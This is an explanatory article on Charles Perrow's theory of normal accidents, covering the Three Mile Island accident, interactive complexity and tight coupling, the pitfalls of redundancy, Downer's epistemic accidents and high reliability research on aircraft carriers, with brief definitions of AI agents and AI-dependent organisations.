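# Perrow's theory of normal accidents and whether it applies to organisations that depend on AI

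## The Three Mile Island accident and the terms it gave rise to

A normal accident, or system accident, is an accident in which several failures interact in a way that designers did not anticipate and operators could not understand in time. The American sociologist Charles Perrow (1925–2019) coined the term after a reactor partly melted down at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. He called such accidents normal because their possibility is inherent in the system, not because they are frequent. He applied the idea to nuclear plants, chemical works, aircraft and ships, and researchers now disagree about whether it also fits organisations that rely on artificial intelligence for their core work.

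### The accident of 28 March 1979

The reactor at Three Mile Island Unit 2 heated water in a pressurised primary loop. That water passed through steam generators, where it boiled water in a separate secondary loop, and the steam drove a turbine. The secondary loop therefore both generated electricity and carried heat away from the core. The pressuriser, a tank containing water and steam, regulated pressure in the primary loop and had a relief valve on top.

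At 36 seconds past 4 a.m., the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. A crew had been clearing a clogged pipe in the polishers, which purify this feedwater, and water had probably leaked into the air lines that work the polishers' valves. The same leak had happened at least twice before. The turbine shut down within two seconds. Pressure in the primary loop rose, the relief valve opened, and eight seconds in, the control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. These responses followed the design, and the control room crew saw a turbine trip, an event they had trained for. But a reactor core keeps producing heat after shutdown, at first about 6 percent of its earlier output, and the plant still had to remove it.

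The emergency feedwater pumps started automatically, and fourteen seconds into the accident an operator checked and saw them running. However, a closed valve on each of the two supply lines kept water from reaching the steam generators. Two panel lights showed that the valves were shut, but a yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why he missed the other. Staff had closed both valves two days earlier for a routine test. Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, assumed that they had never reopened them, though investigators could not rule out that someone had mistakenly closed them again later. The operator had no particular reason to suspect that either valve was closed. The plant had one or two thousand valves, and staff testified that they expected to find one or two out of position at times. Eight minutes into the accident, an operator noticed the closed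 valves and opened them. The delay made no significant difference to the outcome, but it added to the confusion.

The relief valve's failure mattered far more. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had dropped enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open. Coolant poured out of the primary loop for the next 2 hours and 22 minutes. A light on the panel indicated that the valve no longer had the electric power that opened it, and the crew concluded that it had shut. The light had been installed after an earlier failure of the same valve. According to Perrow, it showed only whether a signal had gone to the valve, not whether the valve had moved.

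The temperature of the drain pipe below the valve was a second clue. An emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. But the valve had been leaking for weeks, and the crew had got used to readings close to that figure. The shift supervisor recalled temperatures of around 230°F and attributed them to heat left over from when the valve had opened as designed. The computer had recorded 285°F, but its printout was running an hour or more late. Perrow suspected that the operators misread the live display because the higher number did not fit what they already believed.

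Two minutes into the accident, with pressure still falling, two emergency pumps began forcing about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the primary loop. The operators now had contradictory readings, as the low pressure suggested that the loop was losing water, while the rising level in the pressurizer suggested that it had too much. No instrument could resolve the contradiction. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the vessel around the core was always full in normal operation, so it had no water-level gauge, and staff inferred the level from the pressurizer. About two and a half minutes after the pumps came on, an operator made the most damaging decision of the accident, shutting one pump down and cutting the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Soon afterwards the water in the core began to flash into steam, which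 pushed water up into the pressurizer. The level there rose further, making the decision look right.

The operators cut the water because they had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, a condition known as "going solid". Without its cushion of steam, the pressure becomes hard to control and pipes may break. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had cut back the same pumps in a very similar accident, and an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the manufacturer of the Three Mile Island reactor, wrote a memo to warn other plants. The memo had still not left the company when the Three Mile Island accident happened, partly because some engineers there shared the operators' fear that leaving the pumps on would make reactors go solid.

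Soon after 5 a.m. the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam along with water, and the crew turned them off to prevent damage. The water level fell below the top of the core, and the exposed part overheated. At 6:22 someone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak, though witnesses disagree about whose idea it was. More than half the core melted. The release of radioactivity was very small. The NRC puts the average dose to the two million people nearby at about 1 millirem, compared with 6 for a chest X-ray.

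The presidential commission that investigated the accident mostly blamed the operators. Consultants from the Essex Corporation, working for the NRC, instead blamed the equipment design, the way the control room presented information, the emergency procedures and the training. Perrow went further and called most of the operators' mistakes "retrospective errors", meaning that investigators can see them as errors only once they know how the accident went. One commissioner conceded that the crew had to decide about the pumps before anyone could know that cutting them was wrong. This defence seems strong for the pumps but is weaker for the drain pipe, because another written procedure told the crew to close the backup valve when the pipe reached 130°F, and they had grown used to running well above that temperature. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins later argued that the whole accident had ordinary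 causes.

### How Perrow came to study it

Perrow, who studied organisations, had never thought about industrial accidents until the commission asked him to take part, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*. His CV lists the background paper he wrote for the commission in 1979, "TMI--A Normal Accident". He followed it with the 1981 article in the journal *Society* and then the book *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after finding no coherent theory of accidents in engineering or social science. The 1999 edition added an afterword on later disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl.

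In 1981 Perrow wrote of parts that are "highly interactive, or 'tightly coupled'", as if these were one property. By 1984 he had separated them. This distinction is essential to his theory, in which a system is prone to normal accidents only if it has both properties. He argued that such a system will eventually have a normal accident, however well people run it.

### Incidents, accidents and the ways things fail

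Perrow divided a system into four levels. Ohio University's *Normal Accidents*, a chapter-by-chapter review of his book, illustrates them with a nuclear plant. A valve is a part, a steam generator made of many parts is a unit, the secondary cooling loop is a subsystem, and the plant is the system. Perrow called an event an incident if the damage stayed within a part or a unit, even if the plant had to shut down, and an accident if the damage reached a subsystem or the whole system.

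Perrow then divides accidents by how their failures connect. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow a sequence that someone anticipated. When a dam cracks and gives way, for example, everybody understands what happens next even if nobody can stop it. A system accident involves "the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures". Perrow counted four failures at Three Mile Island: the loss of feedwater, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. All four came within the first thirteen seconds. In *Accidents, Normal*, a 2001 encyclopedia article, Perrow held that the crew could easily have handled any one of them if it had occurred alone.

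Perrow opened his book with an everyday example of such an accident, which Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* summarises. On the morning of a job interview, the applicant's coffee pot breaks, and then the applicant finds that the car keys are locked in the house. A neighbour's car has a failed generator, and a strike has stopped the buses. Each problem is trivial and each has a backup. Together they make the applicant miss the interview, and no single one is the cause.

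System accidents are a small minority of accidents. US nuclear plants were filing roughly 3,000 event reports a year. According to Ohio University, Perrow estimated that 90 percent of these described incidents and 10 percent accidents, and that perhaps 5 to 10 percent of the accidents were system accidents. That is 15 to 30 system accidents a year, nearly all of them harmless to the public.

Perrow listed six things that can fail, which he shortened to DEPOSE: design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and environment. Any of them could ruin a dinner. The oven dial may have unreadable markings (design), the thermostat may stick (equipment), the recipe may leave out a step (procedures), the cook may misread it (operators), the milk may be sour (supplies), or the street may lose power (environment).

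Engineers guard against such failures with redundancy, meaning backup parts, people or checks that take over when the first one fails. Redundancy works badly against a common-mode failure, in which several parts fail at once because they share a cause. Perrow's example is a heat exchanger that cools one subsystem and warms another. When it breaks, both subsystems go wrong, and the operators face two sets of symptoms mixed together. Designers still link subsystems this way because using waste heat saves fuel.

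### Signs of complexity and coupling

Perrow calls an interaction linear if it belongs to the expected sequence of work, or if it is unplanned but plainly visible. An interaction is complex if it is unfamiliar or unexpected, and either hidden or hard to understand at the time. Interactive complexity is the degree to which a system's parts can affect one another in these unplanned, unfamiliar or invisible ways. Size has little to do with complexity. A long assembly line has many parts, but almost all of its interactions are linear. Even in the systems most exposed to system accidents, perhaps 90 percent of interactions are linear, rather than 99 percent. Perrow listed eight signs of complexity.

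| Sign of complexity | In a linear system | Everyday illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Parts stand well apart | A washing machine leaks onto the fuse box below |
| Common-mode connections | Each part has its own connection | A freezer and its thaw alarm share one socket |
| Interconnected subsystems | Separate subsystems | A car's heater takes its warmth from the engine, so one coolant leak affects both |
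| Limited substitutions | Easy substitutions | A coffee machine takes only one make of capsule |
| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops | A microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and howls |
| Multiple, interacting controls | Separate controls, each with one purpose | Two shower taps each change both heat and flow |
| Indirect information | Direct information | An oven light shows that the power is on, not that the oven is hot |
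| Limited understanding | Extensive understanding | A baker keeps a sourdough starter going without knowing why it sometimes dies |

Much of the harm at Three Mile Island resulted from indirect information, namely the valve light and the water level that staff had to infer.

Tight coupling is the absence of slack, so that a change in one part quickly affects others before anyone can intervene. The plant offers a measurable case. Steam generators of the Babcock & Wilcox design could boil dry in two or three minutes after losing feedwater, Perrow noted, against 15 or 30 minutes in two designs from other firms. A crew with half an hour might well have found the closed valves first. His signs of coupling are these:

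| Sign of tight coupling | In a loosely coupled system | Everyday illustration |
|---|---|---|
| No delay possible | Work can wait | Milk coming to the boil needs attention now; a stew does not |
| Fixed order of steps | The order can change | Primer has to go on before paint |
| Only one method | Alternative methods exist | A single bridge leads to an island |
| Little slack in supplies, equipment or staff | Some to spare | A café has one barista, and she is ill |
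| Buffers and backups only where designers put them | Backups turn up by chance | A skydiver has the reserve parachute or nothing |
| Only planned substitutes work | People can improvise | A spare wheel has to fit the car, but any crate can replace a broken stool |

Complexity and coupling vary independently, and Perrow charted systems on both. A dam is linear and tightly coupled, while a post office is linear and loosely coupled. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another lecturer can stand in for an absent one and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, which is the combination that worried Perrow.

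### AI agents and AI-dependent organisations

To apply this vocabulary to AI, we also need to define an AI agent, which is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as code, databases or other software. For example, a shop might give an agent a complaint about a late parcel, and the agent would look up the order, check the courier's records, issue a refund and write to the customer, with nobody approving the steps in between.

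An organisation is AI-dependent if it does its core work through AI systems that it cannot quickly replace or fully check. For example, an insurer is AI-dependent if AI models decide its claims and it no longer employs enough assessors to take over the work or to review more than a sample of the decisions. The term does not cover an insurer whose assessors decide claims themselves and use a chatbot to tidy up their letters.

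## Perrow's argument that some accidents cannot be prevented

In its strongest form, Perrow's argument that some accidents are inevitable has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Small failures happen all the time in any large system, and nobody can eliminate them all.
2. In an interactively complex system, some of these failures will combine in ways that the designers did not foresee, because there are too many possible combinations to examine.
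3. While this is happening, the operators cannot work out what is wrong, because they cannot see the parts interacting or because their instruments mislead them.
4. In a tightly coupled system, the damage spreads before they work it out, and they have little to fall back on except safeguards that designers built for the failures they had foreseen.
5. Extra safety devices and better management cannot close this gap, since the devices add interactions of their own and no way of running an organisation suits both complexity and tight coupling.
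6. Therefore, a system with both properties will have a system accident if it operates for long enough.

Perrow used "normal" to mean inherent rather than frequent, as death is normal for human beings although each of us dies only once. He thought such accidents were uncommon or even rare, but did not find this reassuring where a single one could be a catastrophe. The sociologist John Downer (2010) notes in *Anatomy of a Disaster* that Perrow counted Three Mile Island as a normal accident but not Bhopal, Chernobyl or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

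### Small failures and the ways they combine

Few people dispute that large systems always contain small faults. Valves stick, fuses blow, tags cover warning lights, and the plant keeps running. Downer points out that engineers could have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island by designing a near-perfect, ten-million-dollar valve, but they could not have designed every part to that standard. Before the accident, nothing distinguished the faults that mattered from the countless others. Most accident researchers, following the British sociologist Barry Turner, look for warnings that an organisation missed. If Perrow is right, a normal accident may have no warnings that anyone could have recognised in time.

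The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. A system with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 parts make 45 pairs and 100 parts make 4,950. Four failures combined at Three Mile Island, and 100 parts can form about 3.9 million groups of four. Downer argues that the odds against any particular chain of trivial faults may be a billion to one, but a system with millions of parts has billions of possible chains. If there were exactly a billion independent chains, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening in a given year, the chance of at least one that year would be about 63 percent.

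This arithmetic shows that designers cannot check every combination, but it doesn't show that a system is dangerous, because most pairs of parts never affect each other. Perrow's argument depends on unplanned links, which nobody can count in advance.

*normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), a set of extracts from Perrow's book, includes his example of such a link, the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*. The ship was travelling up the Mississippi near New Orleans when it scraped a sunken wreck that some charts showed in the wrong place. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat and leaked past a shaft seal into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew sprayed water on the fire, but the water spread the oil. Later, a trained fire team opened a door and met a series of explosions. They shut the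 door and abandoned that part of the ship because they believed the oil was still producing explosive gas. The explosions had in fact come from three small gas tanks bursting in the heat. The tanks had been stored just inside the door, to be exchanged for full ones.

No designer had meant to connect the oil tank with the engine room, and the crew could not see the connection in time. But the crew had also tied open an important fire door, which let the fire spread. The explosion fits Perrow's argument well, but ordinary precautions could probably have prevented some of the later damage.

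### The chart of interaction and coupling

Perrow's chart of complexity and coupling has four quarters, and these are some of the systems he placed in each:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, railways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants |
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing, the post office | Universities, research and development firms |

Railways are tightly coupled because trains share a track, cannot steer around each other and take a long way to stop. Their interactions are mostly linear, since staff can easily foresee the effects of a blocked line or a broken-down train. Most factories also work in a sequence that everybody understands, but they have more slack. They can store half-finished goods, repair a faulty batch later or make the parts in a different order.

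The positions on Perrow's chart are matters of degree, and they can change. Perrow thought that better organisation and technology had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled. The positions also depend on judgement. Perrow put assembly lines with the rest of manufacturing, on the loosely coupled side, whereas Downer calls them tightly coupled because a failure at one point halts the whole line. This disagreement does not affect the extreme cases, but it makes the middle of the chart hard to use, and Perrow admitted that his reasoning might be circular.

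### The dilemma of control

Perrow also uses the chart to suggest who should have authority in each kind of system. Complex systems need decentralised authority. Nobody can write a procedure for an unforeseen interaction, so the people closest to the trouble must be free to investigate and improvise. Tightly coupled systems need centralised authority because what an operator does in one part quickly affects all the others. Operators therefore need to promptly follow procedures that engineers have analysed beforehand, rather than experiment.

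A railway can therefore centralise, and a university can leave most decisions to its departments. A post office can do either. A nuclear plant needs central control and local discretion at the same time, and Perrow argued that it cannot fully have both, because people trained to follow instructions exactly are poorly prepared to depart from them, and people used to deciding for themselves are poorly prepared to follow instructions exactly. According to Ohio University, he concluded that every nuclear plant will be "badly run" in one way or the other.

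Three Mile Island shows how central rules can do harm. The crew obeyed the rule against "going solid", which means letting the pressurizer fill completely with water, and in doing so deprived the core of water. However, more freedom might not have saved them, because they had no gauge for the water level in the core and could have improvised just as badly.

Researchers who study highly reliable organisations reply that leaders can set firm priorities while leaving urgent decisions to those nearest the danger. *High reliability organizations* (2019) includes this arrangement among the features of such organisations. Perrow's dilemma does not rule it out. The dilemma supports the claim that any arrangement will be weaker in one respect or the other, but gives little indication of how many accidents the weakness will cause.

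### When "inevitable" is not enough

Suppose that each of 100 plants has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident every year, and that accidents are independent. Over 20 years, the plants run for a total of 2,000 plant-years, so the chance of no accident is 0.999^2,000, or about 14 percent, and the chance of at least one is about 86 percent. Someone who spent those 20 years at a single plant would have a 98 percent chance of never seeing an accident there. People who run a plant can therefore have good reason to feel safe even though the industry will probably have an accident.

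But any chance above zero leads to an accident in the long run. If each plant's yearly chance were 1 in 100,000, the 100 plants would have only a 2 percent chance of an accident in 20 years, yet they would more likely than not have one within 700 years. Dams will also fail eventually by this reasoning, even though they are linear systems. Perrow therefore has to show that people cannot make the chance of an accident low enough to be acceptable, not just that an accident is inevitable.

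Perrow argued that better design could make nuclear power safer only to a limited extent. The main American reactors were enlarged versions of submarine reactors, which had to be light and responsive. He thought engineers could probably build reactors that responded more slowly and left more room for error, but even these would have to remove heat from their fuel for days after a shutdown.

He also argued that the industry had too little experience to know how safe it was. US plants had run for about 500 reactor-years by the time of Three Mile Island, but fewer than 35 of those came from reactors as large as the one that failed. Even if each large reactor had a 1 in 100 chance of a serious accident per year, ten times the figure above, there would be about a 70 percent chance of seeing none in 35 reactor-years.

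The industry has now run for far longer, so this argument is weaker than it was in 1984. The calculation also assumes that the yearly chance of an accident stays the same, but Perrow himself gives air traffic control as an example of people reducing it. An accident is inevitable in a useful sense only if people could not also reduce that chance in the system in question.

### How redundancy can cause accidents

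Engineers usually lower the chance of an accident through redundancy. The mathematician John von Neumann proposed in 1956 that a computer could be more reliable than its parts if several identical machines did the same calculation and the majority decided the answer. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, explains that redundancy also lets engineers claim levels of reliability that they could never test. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires each safety-critical element of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Engineers cannot test a part for that long, but they can measure how often each redundant part fails and multiply those probabilities to estimate how often all of them would fail together.

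Take two backups that each fail 1 time in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each one's failures come from a cause they share, such as a common power supply:

- The shared cause disables both of them 1 time in 1,000.
- Each also fails separately 0.9 percent of the time, and these separate failures coincide about 1 time in 12,300.
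- Together, this makes about 1 in 925.

The pair is now nearly eleven times as likely to fail as the simple multiplication suggests. A third backup with the same weakness would barely help, because the chance of all three failing would still be about 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in a million for three independent backups.

Engineers have discovered some shared causes of failure only when several parts failed together. In June 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean. The industry had thought the loss of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. The engines restarted after the plane lost height and left the ash cloud. In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three of the plane's hydraulic systems. In 1996, the guidance computer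 of the European rocket Ariane 5 shut down because its software had generated a number too large for it to handle. The identical backup computer shut down for the same reason, and the rocket broke apart 39 seconds into its first flight.

These cases show that redundancy can help less than engineers expect. Perrow also argued that it can cause accidents. Backups add parts to a system, including the sensors and switches that detect a failure and hand over control. Downer notes that engineers cannot keep duplicating these, because a backup for the switching system would need a switching system of its own. Perrow cited E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who attributed common-mode failures to the complexity that engineers add to their designs, often to prevent those same failures. Perrow also thought the space shuttle had so many backups that even its designers could not predict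 how it would behave.

At the Fermi reactor near Detroit, a safety committee had insisted on adding zirconium sheet as a safety device. The liquid sodium coolant tore a piece loose, which blocked the flow, and part of the core melted. The sheet did not appear on the blueprints. The accident is clear evidence that a safety device can start an accident, but Perrow classified it as a component failure accident, so it is weaker evidence that safety devices produce interactions nobody could have foreseen.

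The American political scientist Scott Sagan extended the argument from machines to people. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear plants. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could make the plants less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his reasoning at length.

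Sagan began with common-mode errors and the number of engines on an airliner. An extra engine can keep the plane flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. He assumed that 40 percent of engine failures are of this destructive kind. Suppose that each engine fails on 1 flight in 1,000 and that the plane can fly on any one engine. In 10,000 flights, engine failures would then bring down:

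- 10 planes with one engine
- about 8 with two
- about 12 with three
- about 16 with four

Two engines are therefore safest on these figures. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis when it decided to give the 777 two engines. The 40 percent is only an assumption, but the pattern holds for any small failure rate, because each new engine adds a risk of fire while the benefit of another spare soon becomes tiny.

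Backups cause further problems when people know about them. A guard may watch less carefully if others are watching too, which Sagan called "social shirking". People may also take more risks because they feel protected, which he called "overcompensation". He cited research that found more children were poisoned after laws required child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles, because parents left the bottles out of the medicine cabinet.

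Sagan's main example of overcompensation is the Challenger disaster of January 1986. Two rubber O-rings sealed a joint in the shuttle's booster rocket, so that the secondary ring would hold if the primary one leaked. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the booster, warned that the cold might affect the primary ring. Four of its senior managers first supported a delay, then changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the secondary ring. But the cold had stiffened both rings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan instead argued that NASA had gradually come to accept a known problem as normal. The two explanations seem compatible, since managers who had grown used to damage in the primary ring would have had more reason to rely on the secondary one.

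Sagan's argument justifies caution about backups more than it justifies rejecting them. Even in his engine example, two engines are safer than one. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that such arguments show that plants should think carefully about the number of guards, but not that extra guards would bring no substantial benefit, a point Sagan accepted. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with increasing numbers of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode errors. Such a simulation can show that the mechanism is coherent, but not how often it operates at real plants. Engineers also have alternatives to redundancy, such as removing a hazard altogether. This is one reason Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability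 Organizations*, consider Perrow too pessimistic.

### What Perrow wanted to abandon, restrict or improve

Perrow did not propose giving up every system that is complex and tightly coupled. He rated technologies by their potential for catastrophe, counting component failure accidents as well as system accidents, and by how much it would cost to replace them. Ohio University gives examples of the three policies that resulted:

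| Policy | When it applies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon | High potential for catastrophe, cheap alternatives | Nuclear power, nuclear weapons |
| Restrict | Somewhat less risk or costlier alternatives | Some marine transport, some DNA research |
| Tolerate and improve | Low risk, costly alternatives or both | Chemical plants, air traffic control, mining, road safety |

Perrow put chemical plants in the same quarter of the first chart as nuclear plants, but he was willing to keep the chemical plants. His recommendations therefore depend on the cost of alternatives as well as on his theory of accidents. Someone could accept all six steps of his argument and still want to keep nuclear power if they thought replacing it would cost more than Perrow believed.

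Perrow's recommendations also depend on which deaths count for more. He objected that risk analysts treat all deaths alike and would see no difference between 50 people dying on a state's roads over a holiday weekend and 50 dying in one town of 100, although the second would destroy a community. He also grouped victims by how much choice they had about the risk. Operators and passengers have some choice, bystanders have very little, and future generations have none and get no benefit from the technology. Many people would agree that these differences matter, but that is a moral judgement that the study of accidents cannot settle.

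Perrow excluded the harm that technologies cause in normal operation, such as pollution from burning fossil fuels. This makes sense in a book about accidents, but it is a serious gap in a guide to energy policy. If a country replaces nuclear power with coal, a comparison of the two should include the deaths from the extra pollution.

### Downer's epistemic accidents

Downer accepts that normal accidents exist but argues that Perrow missed another kind of unavoidable accident. Perrow held that component failure accidents are preventable in principle if engineers test, inspect and measure thoroughly enough. Downer disagrees because the tests and the theories behind them can be wrong. He calls the result an "epistemic accident", which happens when an engineering belief turns out to be false even though people had good reasons to hold it.

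His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988, the Boeing 737 had climbed to 24,000 feet on a short flight from Hilo, Hawaii, when an eighteen-foot section of its fuselage tore away. A flight attendant was swept out of the plane and died, and 65 other people were injured. The pilots landed at Kahului.

Boeing had designed the fuselage to survive a rupture. Strips called tear straps divided the metal skin into panels ten inches square. If a crack reached a strap, it would turn, and the skin would flap open over a small area and let the air out safely. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. Engineers knew that fine cracks could form around rivet holes as the metal aged, but believed these grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them long before they reached 40 inches.

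Boeing had tested these beliefs. Its engineers drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section of fuselage, and the skin flapped open as planned. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, equivalent to twice the plane's intended life, and found no major cracks.

But the test fuselage was new, properly glued and in a dry laboratory. The Aloha plane was 19 years old, flew in warm, salty air and had imperfect bonds between its metal sheets. Salt water seeped into the gaps and corroded the metal, which put extra stress on the rivets. Tiny cracks then formed along a row of rivets and suddenly joined into one crack too long for the tear straps to stop.

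Downer argues that more testing could not have removed this kind of risk entirely. Engineers cannot reproduce every combination of age, climate and manufacturing flaw, so they use their existing theory to help choose which conditions to test. Boeing's engineers believed that the number of flights determined how quickly a fuselage aged, so they tested the effect of repeated flights and left out salt and poor bonding. The plane passed, which seemed to confirm the theory.

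Official investigators also criticised Aloha's maintenance programme, while the airline said it had met every requirement. If the investigators were right, better inspections might have caught the cracks and prevented the accident. Downer concedes that people may read the case differently but says his argument doesn't depend on it. He argues that if even the best engineering knowledge is uncertain, some accidents must come from well-founded beliefs that are false. This seems right, but it doesn't show whether such accidents are common.

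Downer contrasts the two kinds of accident as follows:

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Small faults that interact | A reasonable belief that is false |
| Most likely in | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
| Same accident again? | Unlikely | Likely, until engineers find the cause |
| What engineers learn | Very little | That a theory needs correcting |

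The contrast is overstated for normal accidents, because some evidently do repeat in part and people can learn from them. Downer suggests that the same plant could run for ten thousand years without repeating the accident at Three Mile Island, but a very similar accident had already happened at Davis-Besse, and the memo about it contained a lesson that would have helped.

There is more evidence for the other side of the contrast. In 1954, metal fatigue destroyed two de Havilland Comet airliners within four months, the second before investigators could establish why the first had crashed. The Comet's square windows had concentrated stress at their corners, and airliners have had rounded windows ever since. After the Aloha accident, engineers revised their understanding of fatigue, and Downer reports no similar accident since.

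Downer's account therefore favours changing designs slowly and learning from each failure, whereas Perrow recommended abandoning some technologies. Downer credits much of the safety of modern airliners to this approach, and notes that manufacturers were slow to replace aluminium with composite materials because they would have lost decades of knowledge about how aluminium fails. He still considers some aviation failures preventable, such as the door plug that blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, which he attributes in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* to a simple error in manufacturing or maintenance.

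Aviation took decades and thousands of deaths to learn from its failures. This approach is much harder to apply to nuclear reactors, because there are fewer accidents to learn from and a single one can be a catastrophe.

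## The view that well-run organisations can avoid such accidents

Airlines and manufacturers learned from crashes, but some organisations cannot rely on learning from accidents because their first serious one might be their last. In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed that several such organisations had far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory seemed to predict. Their explanation became high reliability theory, which claims that some organisations run hazardous, complex systems with very few accidents because of how they organise themselves. Sagan, whom *High reliability organizations* quotes, described the theory's central assumption as the belief that good design and management can compensate for the weaknesses of an organisation's members.

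### The Berkeley fieldwork

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin started the project, and Paula Consolini later wrote one of its best-known papers with La Porte. The sociologist Mathilde Bourrier explains in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* (2011) that the group deliberately picked organisations it already considered reliable. These were the US air traffic control system, the electricity operations of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), and peacetime flight operations on two aircraft carriers, the USS Enterprise and the USS Carl Vinson. The group later added PG&E's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

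Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the work began with a one-day workshop aboard the Carl Vinson, where managers from the different organisations felt they faced the same challenges. The researchers soon found formal interviews and questionnaires of little use because they did not yet know enough to ask the right questions. They made intensive case studies instead, which included sailing with the two carriers from California to the South China Sea.

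The carriers were the hardest case. One officer told the researchers to imagine San Francisco airport with a single short runway that rocked from side to side, aircraft taking off and landing at the same time, live bombs lying around, and a crew of 20-year-olds. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft miles apart and tend to stay in their jobs, whereas a carrier has much less room for error and replaces almost its whole crew every forty months or so.

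The clearest safety figures come from the arresting gear, the cables that catch a landing aircraft. Each cable runs to an engine that absorbs the aircraft's momentum, and the crew must set four engines for every landing. Too heavy a setting can tear out the aircraft's hook, and too light a setting can let the aircraft roll off the deck into the sea. In April 1987, the Enterprise made its 250,000th arrested landing, so its crews had made about a million settings. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) found no recorded case of the ship losing an aircraft because of a wrong setting.

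They also asked experienced crew about the rest of the US fleet, and the crew estimated that it had made six or seven serious errors of this kind in twenty years. From this the researchers calculated a rate of about one per million settings. At that rate, a ship would have about a 37 percent chance of making a million settings without a serious error, so the Enterprise's clean record does not show that it was safer than other carriers. The fleet's rate is impressive for work done by hand at such speed. However, a wrong setting is a failure that everybody on board has foreseen, and Perrow would class the result as a component failure accident. The figures therefore provide little evidence about the unforeseen interactions he was worried about.

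### How authority moves

An aircraft carrier has a steep military hierarchy, and the researchers expected constant orders and salutes. During flight operations, they found that the crew behaved more like colleagues. Even the lowest-ranking person on the deck had the authority and the duty to halt flight operations if they saw a danger, without asking a superior. Nobody punished sailors who halted operations by mistake, and those who were right often received public praise. Officers settled most of the next day's flight plan by arguing with each other, and appealed to a superior only when they could not agree.

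La Porte and Consolini distinguished three patterns of authority. In routine work, people follow the hierarchy. When the tempo rises, whoever has the relevant knowledge makes the decisions, whatever their rank. In an emergency, people take up rehearsed roles. They return to the hierarchy when the pressure drops.

According to the theory, reliable organisations resolve Perrow's dilemma between central and local control by centralising the premises of decisions and decentralising the decisions themselves (Haavik, 2021, *Debates and politics in safety science*). Leaders decide what counts as dangerous and what matters most, and train everyone accordingly. On a ship, for example, a deckhand can then act alone and still do roughly what the captain would have wanted.

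The answer is convincing for a carrier, partly because stopping is usually safe there. A pilot who cannot land can normally fly around and try again. At Three Mile Island, shutting down the reactor did not end the danger. Authority can also pass to the person with the relevant knowledge only if such a person is within reach. Nobody in that control room knew the relief valve was open. The engineer who had written the memo about Davis-Besse might have recognised the danger, but he worked for the manufacturer and was not there.

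### Backups, practice and many channels

The carriers relied heavily on redundancy, for decisions as well as equipment. As many as a dozen people around the ship might listen to the channel on which crews confirmed the arresting-gear settings. Rochlin and colleagues noticed that experienced listeners paid little attention to the words but reacted almost instantly to any departure from the routine. The four arresting-gear engines were in separate compartments and had separate crews, so all four could be set wrongly at once only if the tower gave a wrong order, and the tower had further checks.

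This arrangement guards well against common-mode failure. Sagan's warning about social shirking still applies in principle, because each of a dozen listeners could leave the checking to the others. The researchers saw no sign of this, although sailors may well have been more attentive than usual with visitors aboard.

A ship has no room for spare departments, so its people have to back each other up. Some units normally work below capacity and can take over the tasks of a unit that fails. Many officers and senior sailors also know several jobs besides their own. The Combat Direction Center, from which officers would direct a battle, has no duplicate, but people elsewhere on the carrier or on the accompanying ships can do each of its tasks.

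Constant training makes this possible. Nearly everyone on board is learning one job while teaching another, and long-serving petty officers carry their experience from ship to ship. The researchers came to think that the high turnover helped, because newcomers kept questioning old habits, which discouraged complacency. But they also saw how much the system depended on practice. When one carrier lost just two weeks of preparation to budget savings, it had to finish its training during a demanding exercise, with visibly higher risks to crew and equipment. The Enterprise had recently run aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego, and the researchers thought this may have been partly because two exercises that were usually separate had been combined.

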